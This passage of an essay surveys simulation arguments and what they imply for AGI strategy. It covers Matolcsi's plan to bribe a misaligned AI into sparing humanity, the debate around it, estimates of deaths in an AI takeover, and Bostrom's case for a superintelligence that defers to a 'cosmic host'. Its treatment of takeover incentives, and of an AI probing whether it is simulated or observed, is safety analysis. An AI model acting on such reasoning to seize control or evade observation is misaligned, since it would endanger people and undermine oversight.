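But simulators might also be interested in the origin of life, prehistory or the causes of the First World War. Tomasik guesses that only 1% of ancestor simulations would cover the period leading up to space settlement.

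Living at a pivotal time also adds little to the probability that we are simulated. Carlsmith illustrates this with a famous politician and a janitor. Suppose simulators run a million complete histories of Earth, plus a trillion simulations that focus on the politician. If such simulations exist, the odds are already a million to one in favor of the janitor being simulated. The politician's odds are a million times higher, but this barely raises the probability of being simulated, because nearly all the doubt for both of them is about whether anyone runs such simulations.

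### Does the far future still come first?

Suppose there are k short-lived simulated copies of Earth for each unsimulated one, and the people in all of them make the same choices. Helping people alive today does good worth 1 in every copy, or k + 1 in total. Work on the far future pays off only in the unsimulated world, where it is worth V. The far future therefore comes first only if V is greater than k + 1. (You get the same answer if you think of yourself as one person who doesn't know which world is yours. Your chance of being unsimulated is then 1/(k + 1), so far-future work is worth V/(k + 1) to you and near-term help is worth 1.)

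A big enough future might seem to settle the matter. But k grows along with the future, because the computers that would make the future so large could also run the simulations. Let M be the amount of conscious experience in the future, as a multiple of what Earth will contain over the next century or two. If a share F of it consists of simulations of times like ours, then k = F × M. Let D be a discount for how much harder it is to help anyone in the distant future, and T how much more a unit of experience there matters. Tomasik's formula for the value of far-future work relative to near-term help is then

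T × D × M / (F × M + 1)

As M grows, this approaches T × D / F and never exceeds it. With T at 1 and D at one in 1,000, the results are:

| Share of future experience spent simulating our period (F) | Modest future (M = 1 million) | Vast future (M = 10³⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10²⁷ |
| One in a million | 500 | 1,000 |
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One in 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the second row, the modest future contains one simulated Earth for each real one, and the vast future contains 10²⁴. The vast future loses nearly all of its advantage, but working on it is still 1,000 times as good as helping people now. Helping people now is better only if simulations of times like ours make up more than about a thousandth of all future experience.

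Tomasik's own estimates are more favorable to far-future work. He sets F at one in a million and D at one in 1,000. D combines a tenfold discount, because he thinks he is only slightly more likely to do good than harm at such a distance, with a hundredfold discount for the chance that later generations or AIs undo the work. He sets T at 10,000, in case a small part of future experience is enormously more intense than ours. These values make far-future work 10 million times as valuable as near-term help. Without simulations, and with M at 10³⁰, it would be 10³¹ times as valuable. All three inputs are guesses, and T is probably the least reliable.

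This matters even without confidence in the simulation hypothesis. If there is only a 1% chance that anyone runs such simulations, the expected number of copies falls by a factor of 100 and the limit rises from 10 million to a billion, which is still a tiny fraction of 10³¹.

Even if simulations last long enough to give the people inside a far future to influence, a civilization's simulated futures together can't be larger than its real one, because its computers limit how much experience it can simulate. Another objection is that a thousand identical lives may matter no more than one, in which case near-term help loses most of the value it gains from being repeated across copies. The far future would also lose value if its minds were mostly duplicates, though Tomasik thinks they might be more varied.

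### Hanson's advice

In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), Hanson guesses at simulators' motives from the reasons people run simulations and games today. A few would be doing research, but perhaps the vast majority would want entertainment. For instance, someone might pay to attend a turn-of-the-millennium party in a simulation that contains one building and lasts one night. The simulated guests would have no reason to save for retirement, but they would have good reason to keep the paying guest amused.

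Hanson argues more generally that people who might be simulated should live more for today and worry less about people far away, who may be crude programs. He also advises them to be entertaining and try to take part in pivotal events, because simulators may stop simulating anyone they find dull, and to keep famous people happy in case they are visitors from outside the simulation.

This advice has mixed implications for AGI. Helping to build it would put you close to important events. But Hanson also thinks a simulation might end soon after its most interesting event, which is a reason to prolong that event. And because simulators' own history made them rich and powerful, he thinks we should want our world to look as if it is heading the same way, which counts against permanent restraint.

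The least convincing suggestion is that we should care less about strangers because we may be simulated. Tomasik points out that some simulators may create a world with only you in it, but others will do the same for other people, and simulators who want huge numbers of copies of you are probably rare. Carlsmith would be unhappy to see simulation arguments make anyone less altruistic. He thinks even people who take them seriously have reason to act as they would want an unsimulated person to act, partly because they may be unsimulated.

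### Would simulators stop us from running simulations?

The simulators' computer has to do all the work that any simulated computer does. If a simulated world could run a billion simulations, and each of those a billion more, the load would grow without limit. Programmers today usually kill a program like this, and Greene thinks simulators might likewise shut down the simulation. They could instead make the simulated computers fail, or make people lose interest in building them, but that would spoil research into how people really behave.

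His main example is Margaret, a computer scientist who can run millions of simulations of her own past. If a simulated Margaret tries to do the same, her simulation ends. Running the simulations is worth 1 to her if she is unsimulated and −1 if she is simulated, and not running them is worth 0. If p is the probability that she is simulated, given that she runs them, then the expected value of running them is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p.

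The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the original, so her decision to run the program is evidence that the original ran it too, and if the original did, she is almost certainly one of the copies. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should therefore not run it. Causal decision theory (CDT) may not give her a stable answer, because running the program looks more dangerous the surer she is that she will run it. If being shut down were 1,000 times as bad as the results are good, which is closer to our own position, she should run the program only if p is below about one in 1,000.

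Greene concludes that sensible civilizations would not build ancestor simulations. If civilizations generally reason this way, hardly any of them run such simulations and we are probably not in one, which weakens the original worry.

It matters a lot for the ranking whether the danger comes only from ancestor simulations or from superintelligence in general. Greene thinks other kinds of computing are safer, because even a huge machine proving theorems needs a limited and predictable amount of power. Earth could then build superintelligence and simply not simulate its own past. Bostrom has raised a broader possibility, that simulating any civilization as advanced as that would cost too much, so our simulation would end just as we were about to become one. (Simulators who were short of computing power could also slow the program down. Nobody inside would notice, though the total cost would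 be the same.)

Even the broader danger barely changes Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, which assumes that superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Suppose there is a one in three chance that we live in a simulation that ends as soon as superintelligence arrives. Launching superintelligence is then worthwhile if (1 − x) × 2/3 × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The highest acceptable value of x falls only from about 97% to about 96%.

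Bostrom and Greene both claim that if we were about to switch on ancestor simulations, we should be confident that we are in one. Thomas disagrees in *Simulation Expectation* (2024). Suppose the people in the one real world run 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more, and those run none. Only 101 of the 10,101 worlds contain any simulations. Finding simulations in your own world would therefore raise your chance of being in the real one from one in 10,101 to one in 101, which is still low.

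#### Looking for evidence

Greene also worries about experiments that might reveal that we are in a simulation. *Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (2014) explores what we might observe if the universe were simulated on a grid of points in space and time. If the simulators want to know what would have happened in an unsimulated world, our finding such a grid could ruin their experiment.

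*Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) replies to a newspaper article that gave a similar warning against testing whether we are simulated. The danger would require simulators who can create a universe and notice at once when we find them out, yet cannot react to a warning printed years earlier. They have presumably also run many other worlds in which somebody thought of looking. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham (2024), in *Ancestor simulations and the Dangers of Simulation Probes*, also dispute Greene's advice. The risk from looking seems small, since an unsimulated civilization might run the same experiments and even misread the results.

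#### Control over how AGI turns out

Simulators could rewrite an AI, stop it from taking over or restart the world after a disaster. If they want to learn how AGI usually turns out, though, they have good reason not to interfere, and whether our AI is aligned will depend on the same things as in an unsimulated world. Simulators who wanted entertainment might step in, but nobody here can predict when. Relying on them would also be disastrous in the unsimulated world, where there is nobody to step in. (Someone might build simulations specifically to influence what an AI does, which is a different matter.)

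If we are simulated, we might influence the simulators' world by showing them how our choices turn out. Tomasik thinks this matters little, because one simulation among a great many is like one answer in a survey of 5,000 people, and because we don't know whether we would want to help with the simulators' goals.

### How much can the argument establish?

Carlsmith thinks the most familiar version of the simulation argument fails. Suppose our descendants will run many simulations of the 21st century, but the details of ordinary life will have been lost by then, so none of the simulated people will own exactly the books on your shelf. If you believe this, you can conclude that you are not simulated, because you own those books. Most of us would accept the same reasoning if our descendants were going to simulate only squid people. We would conclude that we are not simulated because we are not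 squids, even though the reasoning feels like a cheat when it relies on books.

Carlsmith's better version starts from what you could reasonably expect before seeing anything. In a world with one real Earth and nine simulated ones, your books are no more likely to appear on the real Earth than in any particular simulation, so you should give each of the ten possibilities, including the real Earth, a probability of 10%. The squid case works much the same way, since humans who expect to simulate squids might themselves be simulated by some other animal.

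We can't be confident that we are unsimulated if we are also confident that simulated people in situations like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. But we can still avoid thinking that we are simulated by doubting that there are so many simulations.

Carlsmith is wary even of this version, because similar reasoning can let huge numbers of imagined observers outweigh any evidence. Even if all of science showed that nobody could ever run a simulation, someone could still imagine a world with a trillion trillion simulations of scientists discovering that, and argue that we are far more likely to be in one of those simulations than outside them.

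Thomas has a stronger argument, which doesn't require anyone to believe that simulations are common. Suppose that if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that our descendants run no simulations like our world and a 10% chance that they run 100 of them. The expected number is 10. Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated are then at least 10 to 1, provided the rest of our evidence has no bearing on the matter. (It might have some. If we know that our universe is vast and mostly lifeless, for example, and simulators would only make theirs look that way, we have evidence that ours is real.)

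The calculation behind this assigns 9 units of weight to "no simulations" and 1 to "many simulations, and we are real". The principle of indifference then gives 100 units to "many simulations, and we are in one", compared with 10 for the other two combined.

Replying to an earlier version, Carlsmith asks why the 9 to 1 ratio should stay the same once we accept the principle of indifference. We could instead keep 90% on "no simulations" and divide the other 10% equally among the 101 histories in the "many simulations" case. Then "many simulations, and we are real" gets about 0.1%, and the probability that we are simulated is just under 10%.

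If the 90% and 10% are the probabilities of the two kinds of world before we consider our own existence, the self-indication assumption (SIA) gives Thomas's answer and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives the lower one. The lower answer has an odd implication too, because anyone who accepts it should be about 99.9% sure that if we are unsimulated, our descendants will never run those simulations, even if they seem quite likely to.

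### Physical objections

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and a low-resolution Earth that is still detailed enough to match observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, the energy or power needed is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. He concludes that no universe with the same properties as ours could simulate ours, however advanced its technology.

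That leaves open simulators whose universe has very different physics, as Vazza says. It also leaves open simulations that need less computation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, whose authors published a reply in the same journal, praises the calculation but objects that it doesn't address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom's estimate of the computation required assumes a simulation of human minds, with the surroundings filled in only as far as people would notice. A simulator could then supply a plausible neutrino reading when a physicist looks at the detector, without tracking every particle in the Earth.

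We don't know how much a simulator could leave out. Tomasik suggests that in an accurate simulation of Earth, soil, weather and oceans might take up almost all the computing. Bostrom expects many simulations because our own descendants could easily run them. His argument would lose much of its support if even the least demanding convincing simulation took too much computing to be practical under our physics, since we know nothing about how many simulations people in a universe with different physics would run. We would then have a reason to lower the probability that we are simulated, but we could not rule it out.

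Popular Science's *Why we (probably) aren't living in a computer simulation* reports a mathematical argument that a simulated universe is impossible in principle. Showing that some questions about the universe have no computable answer would not be enough to prove this. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a simple grid of cells that switch on and off. Any laptop can run it step by step, even though no general method can predict what every pattern in it will eventually do.

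### The ranking with simulated copies included

On the earlier illustrative scale, permanent restraint was worth 1 and a risky project with a 10% chance of aligned expansion was worth 10. This example adds simulated copies of Earth where people make the same choice and face the same odds. Each copy runs for a few more generations, which are worth 0.001 if people survive. Misaligned AI kills everyone immediately.

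| | No copies | 20,000 copies | 200,000 copies | 200,000 copies that end if anyone builds superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned expansion | 100 | 120 | 300 | 100 |
| Permanent restraint | 1 | 21 | 201 | 201 |
| Risky project | 10 | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Misaligned expansion or extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simulated copies add to the value of any option that keeps people alive in the near future, so restraint ranks above the risky project once there are about 10,000 copies. Restraint ranks above guaranteed aligned expansion only if superintelligence ends the simulations and there are more than 99,000 copies.

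The scale favors restraint, though. If value is proportional to resources, a full reachable universe is worth vastly more than 100 times what humanity could do at home, and restraint would need correspondingly more simulated copies to outrank the risky project. With Tomasik's values for T and F, a vast settled future is worth about 10 billion times as much as the near-term lives in all the simulated copies, so the risky project stays far ahead. D doesn't enter this comparison because it concerns how well we can steer the future, not how good the future is. The table's order is more plausible if value levels off quickly as resources grow, or if simulators devote a large part of their computing to times like ours.

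Misaligned expansion and extinction rank equally in simulated copies of our world, however many copies there are. Everyone dies in both cases, and the copies contain no galaxies for an AI to settle or for aliens to take. Simulators might restart the world afterwards, but they could do that after either disaster. Any difference between the two outcomes therefore comes from the unsimulated world.

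## Could distant agents or simulators give a misaligned AI reason to spare us?

Most of the comparisons so far have assumed that a misaligned AI kills everyone once it takes control, but a very small reason to spare us might be enough to prevent that. Paul Christiano, in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing us. Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would give up well under a billionth of its resources. Keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth.

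Nearly all of what a misaligned AI would lose by sparing us comes from delay. Each year of delay puts three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, out of reach, and the loss of one planet is negligible by comparison. Because the AI would give up so little, somebody elsewhere might be willing to trade for our survival.

### Matolcsi's proposal

Versions of this idea go back to at least 2007. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns it into a concrete plan. Suppose a civilization like ours solves alignment and settles a large part of its universe. It then spends a little of what it has on simulating societies that are about to build AGI. The simulations have to fool an AI that is clever enough to take over a planet but hasn't yet built anything much smarter than itself. (If software isn't convincing enough, the simulators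 could use real planets under a false sky.)

When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the simulators watch it. To earn a reward, it has to prevent rival AIs, leave people otherwise unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to work out whether its world is real. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms people or starts testing whether it is in a simulation, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

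An AI that takes over the unsimulated Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to follow the same rules. It can then settle space. As it does, it will become more confident that its universe is real, but by then it will already have rewritten itself.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward for each person the AI killed while taking over, but would still give two planets if any free human population survived. He would also give two for uploads, provided they were conscious in much the way people are. He would give another ten if the AI improved life on Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't object to. He published the plan partly so that a future AI might read it and conclude that civilizations like ours really do such things.

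### How much would the simulators have to pay?

If an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and sparing Earth would lose it one planet in reality but gain it ten in such a simulation, it should spare Earth whenever the chance of being in the simulation is above 1 in 11. Ten planets would not make up for losing three galaxies, so Matolcsi would raise the reward to more than whatever each AI expected to lose.

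Let c be the cost of sparing Earth and r the reward, both as fractions of a reachable universe, and let p be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations. Sparing Earth is worthwhile if

p × r > (1 − p) × c

The probability p depends on how many simulations there are. Let q be the share of worlds like ours in which people solve alignment, and suppose that each of those worlds runs N simulations. Then p/(1 − p) = qN/(1 − q), and the condition becomes

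N × r > c × (1 − q)/q

The left side is the total that each successful civilization gives. It makes no difference to this AI whether the civilization divides that total among a million simulations or puts it all into one, so Soares thinks the simulations themselves add nothing to the argument. He accepts a condition of the same form. If humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of what it owns there, then 1/(X × Y) must exceed what the AI gives up by sparing us.

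The table shows the share of its resources that a successful civilization would have to give up. The last column uses Matolcsi's upper limit on the loss from a year's delay if other civilizations are expanding too. That limit assumes the nearest ones are at least 100 million light years away.

| Share of worlds that solve alignment (q) | AI keeps uploads only (c = one in a trillion) | A year's delay, no neighbours (c = one in 5 billion) | A year's delay, with neighbours (c = one in 100 million) |
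|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 10% | 1 in 110 billion | 1 in 560 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 10 times everything it has |

If alignment is about as likely to succeed as to fail, we would have to give up only a tiny fraction of the universe (last column). If everyone now alive got an equal share of the universe, 80 people's shares would be enough. With a 10% chance of success, it would take about 720.

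The number of simulations does matter for an AI with other kinds of goals. One that cared only about its own survival would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, so it should do so even for a small reward if it was probably in a simulation. Matolcsi hoped that such an AI could even be persuaded to hand power to an aligned successor. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it did, give it a 50% chance if it only spared people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it did neither. But Greenblatt pointed out in the discussion of the proposal that anyone else who could run simulations could make the AI similar offers, and Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the proposal probably fails.

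### Would anyone want to pay?

The deal is bad for a total utilitarian because the successful civilization gives up more than the doomed one gets. It appeals to people who especially want their friends and children to survive. They might happily give up ten distant planets to save Earth, and an AI that values all planets equally gains from the exchange.

Soares doubts that the survivors would choose to give up resources they could use to make their own world better. Matolcsi finds it hard to see how someone could warn people that AI will kill their children, yet be unwilling to spend a billionth of the future's resources to prevent it. His reply requires only that a few survivors care and that the others let them spend their own share.

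But once people have survived and a million years have passed, saving doomed strangers may seem less urgent to them, so Matolcsi wanted to commit himself in advance. The decision theorist Wei Dai answered that nothing we do now can bind us then, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult might well keep such a vow if it cost one part in 100 million of the fortune. After others warned that commitments in acausal trade could be dangerous, he weakened his own to a promise to carry out the trade unless a serious new objection turned up.

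Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this discussion took place, asked why the survivors wouldn't just simulate more Earths in which people live. That would take fewer resources than bribing AIs, and anyone who wants as many good human lives as possible should prefer it. But the plan is meant to save the particular people whom an AI is about to kill in an unsimulated world, and simulating more Earths would not save them.

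### Can the survivors afford everyone who fails?

Soares's main objection is about q. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, the survivors who care most about us are in branches that split from ours recently. But a 20% chance that we solve alignment doesn't mean that 20% of those branches will. The 20% may only reflect our ignorance of how hard the problem is, and nearly all the branches may end the same way. If success required 75 independent quantum events to go our way, each with even odds, only one branch in about 4 × 10²² would survive. There are about 10²² stars in reach, so even by trading away everything they had, the survivors couldn't secure one star for each branch that failed.

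Branches that split off from ours earlier vary more, so more of them survive. But the people in them have less reason to care about us in particular, and far more doomed populations to choose from when deciding whom to help.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt replied that odds like one in 2⁷⁵ are inconsistent with thinking that AI safety work is worthwhile. Quantum chance affects who is conceived, so if one researcher's career lowers the risk of takeover by one in 10 billion, a single chance event a few decades ago changed the odds by about that much, vastly more than one in 2⁷⁵. Even a week of illness for that researcher would change them by roughly one in 10 trillion. Soares answered that he had meant one in 2⁷⁵ as the odds at which a star would be too much to offer, not as an estimate, and agreed that going back 50 years would very likely give better odds than that.

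This helps the proposal less than it seems to. If only one branch in 10 billion survives, a year's delay would cost twice everything the survivors own, even with no alien neighbours, though they could still buy uploads for 1% of what they own. The plan is affordable only if q is much closer to the top of the table. Matolcsi thinks it is, partly because the payers need not have split from us recently. They could be any civilization similar enough to ours to have had the same idea, including versions of humanity that diverged 200 years ago.

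### Which AI should they reward, and for what?

Humans who survived would not know whether the AI that killed everyone elsewhere wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something else. Matolcsi answers that they can choose at random which kind of AI to compensate. If a thousand kinds are equally likely, each takes over in a thousandth of the lost worlds and receives compensation from a thousandth of the successful ones, so the terms are the same as if there were only one kind.

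Soares objected that the simulators would spread their guesses over a huge number of AIs that never arise. Real AIs would then get almost none of the reward, and could tell that they probably weren't simulated. The two men began drafting a bet on this for a panel of judges to settle, but Soares conceded before they finished. Simulators could use real cases, for example by waiting until a young species in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI. Even with invented cases, AIs as a group would end up with more by accepting the trade, as long as none of them could tell whether its case was real or invented.

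Other simulators might reward something other than kindness to humans. Soares asked why they would reward an AI for that kindness rather than for achieving its own goals or making corkscrews. Matolcsi replied that humanity's descendants have an unusually strong reason to simulate this moment, so an AI should consider them first. Another commenter, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, wondered whether we should then be nicer to crows, in case crows evolved intelligence in another world and now reward whoever treats their relatives well. One difference is that many people already worry about AI and might remember that worry, while crows never worried about losing to primates.

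Misaligned AIs could also run simulations. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that if AIs win nearly everywhere, they can run far more simulations than humans can, and could use them to reassure their younger selves that killing humans is safe. This would matter if an AI counted simulations, but by the inequality above it compares the resources it is offered, and giving its younger self resources to take Earth only moves its own resources from one place to another. An AI that values every planet equally would have no reason to offer more than one planet for Earth. Some other agent with a special use for Earth might offer more than humans do, but Matolcsi expects such agents to be rare.

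Soares also regards some versions of the plan as threats. If an AI cares about the average experience of all its copies, humans could create many copies that fare badly unless they obey. A sensible AI will ignore such a threat, since giving in would invite more. Matolcsi wants every AI he creates to end up glad it exists, even one that refuses to cooperate.

None of these replies gives the AI much reason to spare people during the takeover itself. An AI that expected a reward of one ten-millionth of a universe would give up that reward to raise its chance of winning by one in ten million, so it would still use nuclear or biological weapons if they helped. It would also have to make this choice early, when it was worst at predicting what distant agents would do. Like many shrewd people, it might also have no interest in simulation arguments.

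### Aliens as insurers and customers

Most of the compensation for sparing us may come from other evolved life rather than from humanity's own survivors. Greenblatt suggests supposing that evolved life controls 1% of all resources and spends a millionth of them on saving young civilizations from their AIs. That would provide one part in 100 million of all resources, enough to compensate an AI for a year's delay if it has neighbouring civilizations, and 50 times the amount needed if it has none.

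Distant civilizations might offer a misaligned AI resources to spare us as part of a mutual insurance agreement. In Greenblatt's simplest example, three planets each have a 50% chance of AI takeover, and each agrees to spend up to a thousandth of its future resources on rescuing the others. If the risks are independent, everyone survives unless all three planets fail, so each planet's chance of survival rises from 50% to 87.5%. If instead alignment is either easy for everyone or too hard for everyone, all three fail together half the time, and the agreement achieves nothing.

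Soares expects civilizations' failures to be closely linked. He also doubts that competent civilizations would join an insurance pool with us, and compares humanity to a lifelong smoker who asks to join a cancer insurance pool after developing a throat tumour. Greenblatt replies that the smoker could have joined at age ten. An updateless agent would honour the agreement it would have made before it knew how competent it was. Soares thinks the small print would void such a contract, and that capable civilizations could find better insurance.

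The aliens could also bargain for our survival out of kindness, but general kindness may not be enough. Finnveden considers whether evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) could lead a misaligned AI to give humanity a utopia the size of a solar system. This would work only if some distant agents specifically valued preserving civilizations that had not yet built AGI, and valued it more than any other use of those resources. An alien utilitarian who wanted as many happy beings as possible would create them at home. For this reason, one reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that aliens give an AI enough reason to keep us alive at only 5 to 10%. The same reader put the chance that surviving humans do so at about 1%.

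Soares thinks the most likely buyers are aliens whom the AI meets. It might scan human brains before killing people, store the scans using few resources, and sell them hundreds of millions of years later. This requires no acausal reasoning, since the two sides can talk. He conceded the point about simulators but still maintained that the whole proposal reduces to such a sale. Aliens could reveal themselves to an AI and buy its makers, rather than hide and reward the AI for sparing its makers. He accepts that some aliens might do this to honour a bargain, but he expects many to have purposes of their own, so the future they gave us could easily be strange rather than nice. His best guess is still that people should expect "oblivion" after a takeover.

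### What would survival be worth?

An AI with a slight reason to keep humans alive would presumably choose whichever acceptable way used the fewest resources. Greenblatt points out that it might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Turchin suggested that it could move everyone to a space station weighing a trillion tonnes and rebuild an Earth for them a few thousand years later. Whether uploads or stored scans would count as survival depends on what the distant agents or simulators rewarding the AI want, and on what one thinks a person is.

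Counting all the reasons, including the possibility that the AI itself cares about us slightly, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if misaligned AI takes over, with about half of all people dying on average. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin argued instead that because humans would fight back, an AI would probably either win with relatively few deaths or kill everyone. Both estimates are guesses, and small payments affect only some of the ways people could die.

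For people now alive, even these odds put takeover above extinction. If a takeover killed half of them and left the rest with the 40 years that Bostrom's calculation gives them without superintelligence, it would be worth 20 years per person, compared with none for extinction. In that calculation, launching superintelligence would then raise life expectancy if the chance of alignment was above about 1.4%, instead of 2.9%. (This ignores outcomes that are worse than death, which Greenblatt thinks are possible.)

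In impartial terms, humanity's survival on one planet adds very little to the value of the future. On the earlier illustrative scale, leaving humanity its home raises the score of a takeover from 0 to about 1, far below the 25 for extinction without a successor in the example where aliens took half the space. Greenblatt thinks a misaligned takeover is worse than extinction by, for example, an engineered plague. Another intelligent species would probably evolve from the surviving primates, and he would rather leave the future to them than to the AI. Habryka adds that only worlds that solve alignment have anything to trade with, so the possibility of a rescue is no reason to work less on alignment.

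## Should a superintelligence built on Earth defer to a cosmic host?

Agents who could give an AI reason to spare people could also give it reason to do other things they want. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that we should plan for this possibility before we build a superintelligence. The cosmic host is his name for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos, including any other universes. It might consist of galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences, a god or some mixture of these. Bostrom thinks that if its members share norms, we have reason to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, even where we would have chosen differently. The paper is a draft outline in bullet points, and he hedges most of its claims.

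### Why a host probably exists

Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways one could. If we are simulated, there is at least one simulator. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. Some theories of inflation (the rapid expansion of the very early universe) predict a vast number of other universes. Many religions describe beings who would qualify as members of the host. A superintelligence built on Earth might also join the host later.

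Bostrom thinks the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics may make a host more probable without changing what an impartial person should do, because the expected number of simulated histories stays the same. Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether anyone ever runs simulations of our history, and anyone who does runs 1,000 of them. If only one outcome happens, someone who rejects the self-indication assumption (SIA) would put the chance that we are simulated at about 50%. If both outcomes happen, as the interpretation implies, in branches of equal weight, the simulated histories have a total weight of 500 and the real ones a total weight of 1, so we are almost certainly simulated. The expected number of simulated histories is 500 in both cases.

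*God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024), a reply by a religious transhumanist, welcomes Bostrom's conclusion and goes further, arguing that we can't coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. That claim seems too strong, because someone could believe that the universe is finite and that intelligent life has arisen in it only once.

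The existence of a cosmic host is the easiest part of the argument to accept, because the definition requires so little. Bostrom allows that the members might have nothing in common or be at war with each other, in which case the host would give us no norms to respect.

### How its members could come to share norms

The members of a cosmic host might come to want the same things. Any society that has AI advisers and can redesign itself may end up with similar values. Even misaligned AIs might nearly all go wrong in the same direction, whichever civilization builds them, and we know too little about how alignment fails to rule this out.

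Members who want different things could still coordinate. Those who meet could develop rules as people do, and those who never meet could rely on acausal trade. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022), the earlier draft that introduced the host, adds that a civilization might care what others would think of it. Others can disapprove of a type of act even if they never hear of a particular case. Members in conflict might also want a rule that would end the conflict, much as two countries at war might both welcome an arbitrator strong enough to stop the fighting.

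The host may have no physical access to Earth, but it could influence us acausally, by making what it does in places we care about depend on how it expects us to act. It might also reach us later, when civilizations meet. Simulators could presumably intervene already, but might choose not to. Bostrom compares them to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm. The parents could guarantee this with an injection, but refuse to because the choice should be the child's.

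### Reasons to respect the norms

The prudential reason to defer is that the host might treat us, or things we care about, better if we follow its norms. *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The worker has to please the junior manager, but the senior manager's wishes matter too, because they affect how the junior manager will respond.

Bostrom also gives three kinds of moral reason to defer. One comes from the theory of morality in the 2022 draft, in which a community's moral norms are roughly the rules its members would enforce through praise and blame if they corrected their obvious mistakes. Communities can sit inside larger ones, as a family sits inside a country. The cosmic host would be the outermost community, so its norms would be part of what morality is.

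Another reason to defer is ordinary consideration for others. If everyone else in a sleeping compartment has asked to keep the window open, you may have moral reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. Guests follow house rules they find odd, and new immigrants obey laws they had no part in making. But people in these situations can learn what others expect of them, since the other passengers have said what they want and an immigrant can look up the law. We don't have that kind of information about a cosmic host.

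The last moral reason applies if moral realism is true. The host's members would be far better than us at discovering other kinds of facts, and it would be odd if our species, with its particular evolutionary history, were better at discovering moral ones. We can't ask them, but we can try to imagine how our dilemmas would look to someone who evolved elsewhere. We could also save our resources until we know more.

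Bostrom concludes from this that we should build a superintelligence that will be a "good cosmic citizen", one that cooperates, contributes to the common good and doesn't insist on getting its own way. It might be allowed to spend some of its resources on its own purposes, including us. The 2022 draft suggests that we might want our AI to "cherish its parents", and that even a small share of its resources might do a lot for us. Deference could therefore be compatible with a very good life for people now alive.

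Influence over the cosmic host's norms might be allocated by civilization, by population or even by available energy. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us, and he expects Earth's share to be small.

### Would the host want us to build superintelligence?

Humans know little about any cosmic norms and can barely affect anything beyond one planet. A superintelligence could work out the norms better than we can and apply them across a large region. Bostrom therefore thinks the host may want us to build one, provided the host expects our region to be better with a superintelligence than without. Building one that was fully aligned with the host would carry little risk, since it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred that.

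On this argument, the host would rank permanent restraint and extinction without a successor low, because neither leaves a superintelligence here. But a member whose probes could reach our part of space might prefer that we never expand, so that it could take the galaxies itself. If others would recover 84% of Earth's share anyway, as in Riché's best guess, an AI from Earth is needed only for the other 16%. The members with the clearest reason to want us to build a superintelligence are those who can never get here, or who are simulating us to see what we build.

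#### Delay

Bostrom considers three ways a delay could matter to the host. The lost time itself is probably unimportant on a cosmic scale. The effect on the superintelligence's character is potentially important, but he can't tell whether it would be for better or worse. The third is the risk that the delay becomes permanent, which he tentatively thinks is the host's main reason to dislike delays.

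He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead works out how to build superintelligence and stops to double-check its safety measures. Competitors will catch up, which limits how long this pause can last. In the other, opponents of AI persuade world leaders to ban running advanced models for six months. This pause is more likely to be extended, because attitudes could harden and the agencies enforcing the ban could gain power. While the ban lasts, other new technologies could cause extinction, and AI too weak to count as superintelligence could help a regime censor dissent so well that society never changes again.

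But the host shouldn't oppose every pause that risks our never building a superintelligence. Suppose a cooperative superintelligence is worth 1 to the host, none is worth 0, and a pause would raise the chance that ours is cooperative from 50% to 60%. If a quarrelsome superintelligence is also worth 0, the pause is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about a 17% risk that we never build one. If a quarrelsome one is worth −0.5, the limit rises to about 38%. At −1, any pause that leaves some chance of building one is worthwhile. So even someone who accepts the whole argument needs to know how much harm a quarrelsome superintelligence could do to decide which pauses the host would oppose.

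### Would it want us to solve alignment?

An AI's alignment with human values does not determine whether it would be a good neighbour. According to Bostrom, the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. The AI's cooperativeness could depend on its decision theory and on how easily it is satisfied.

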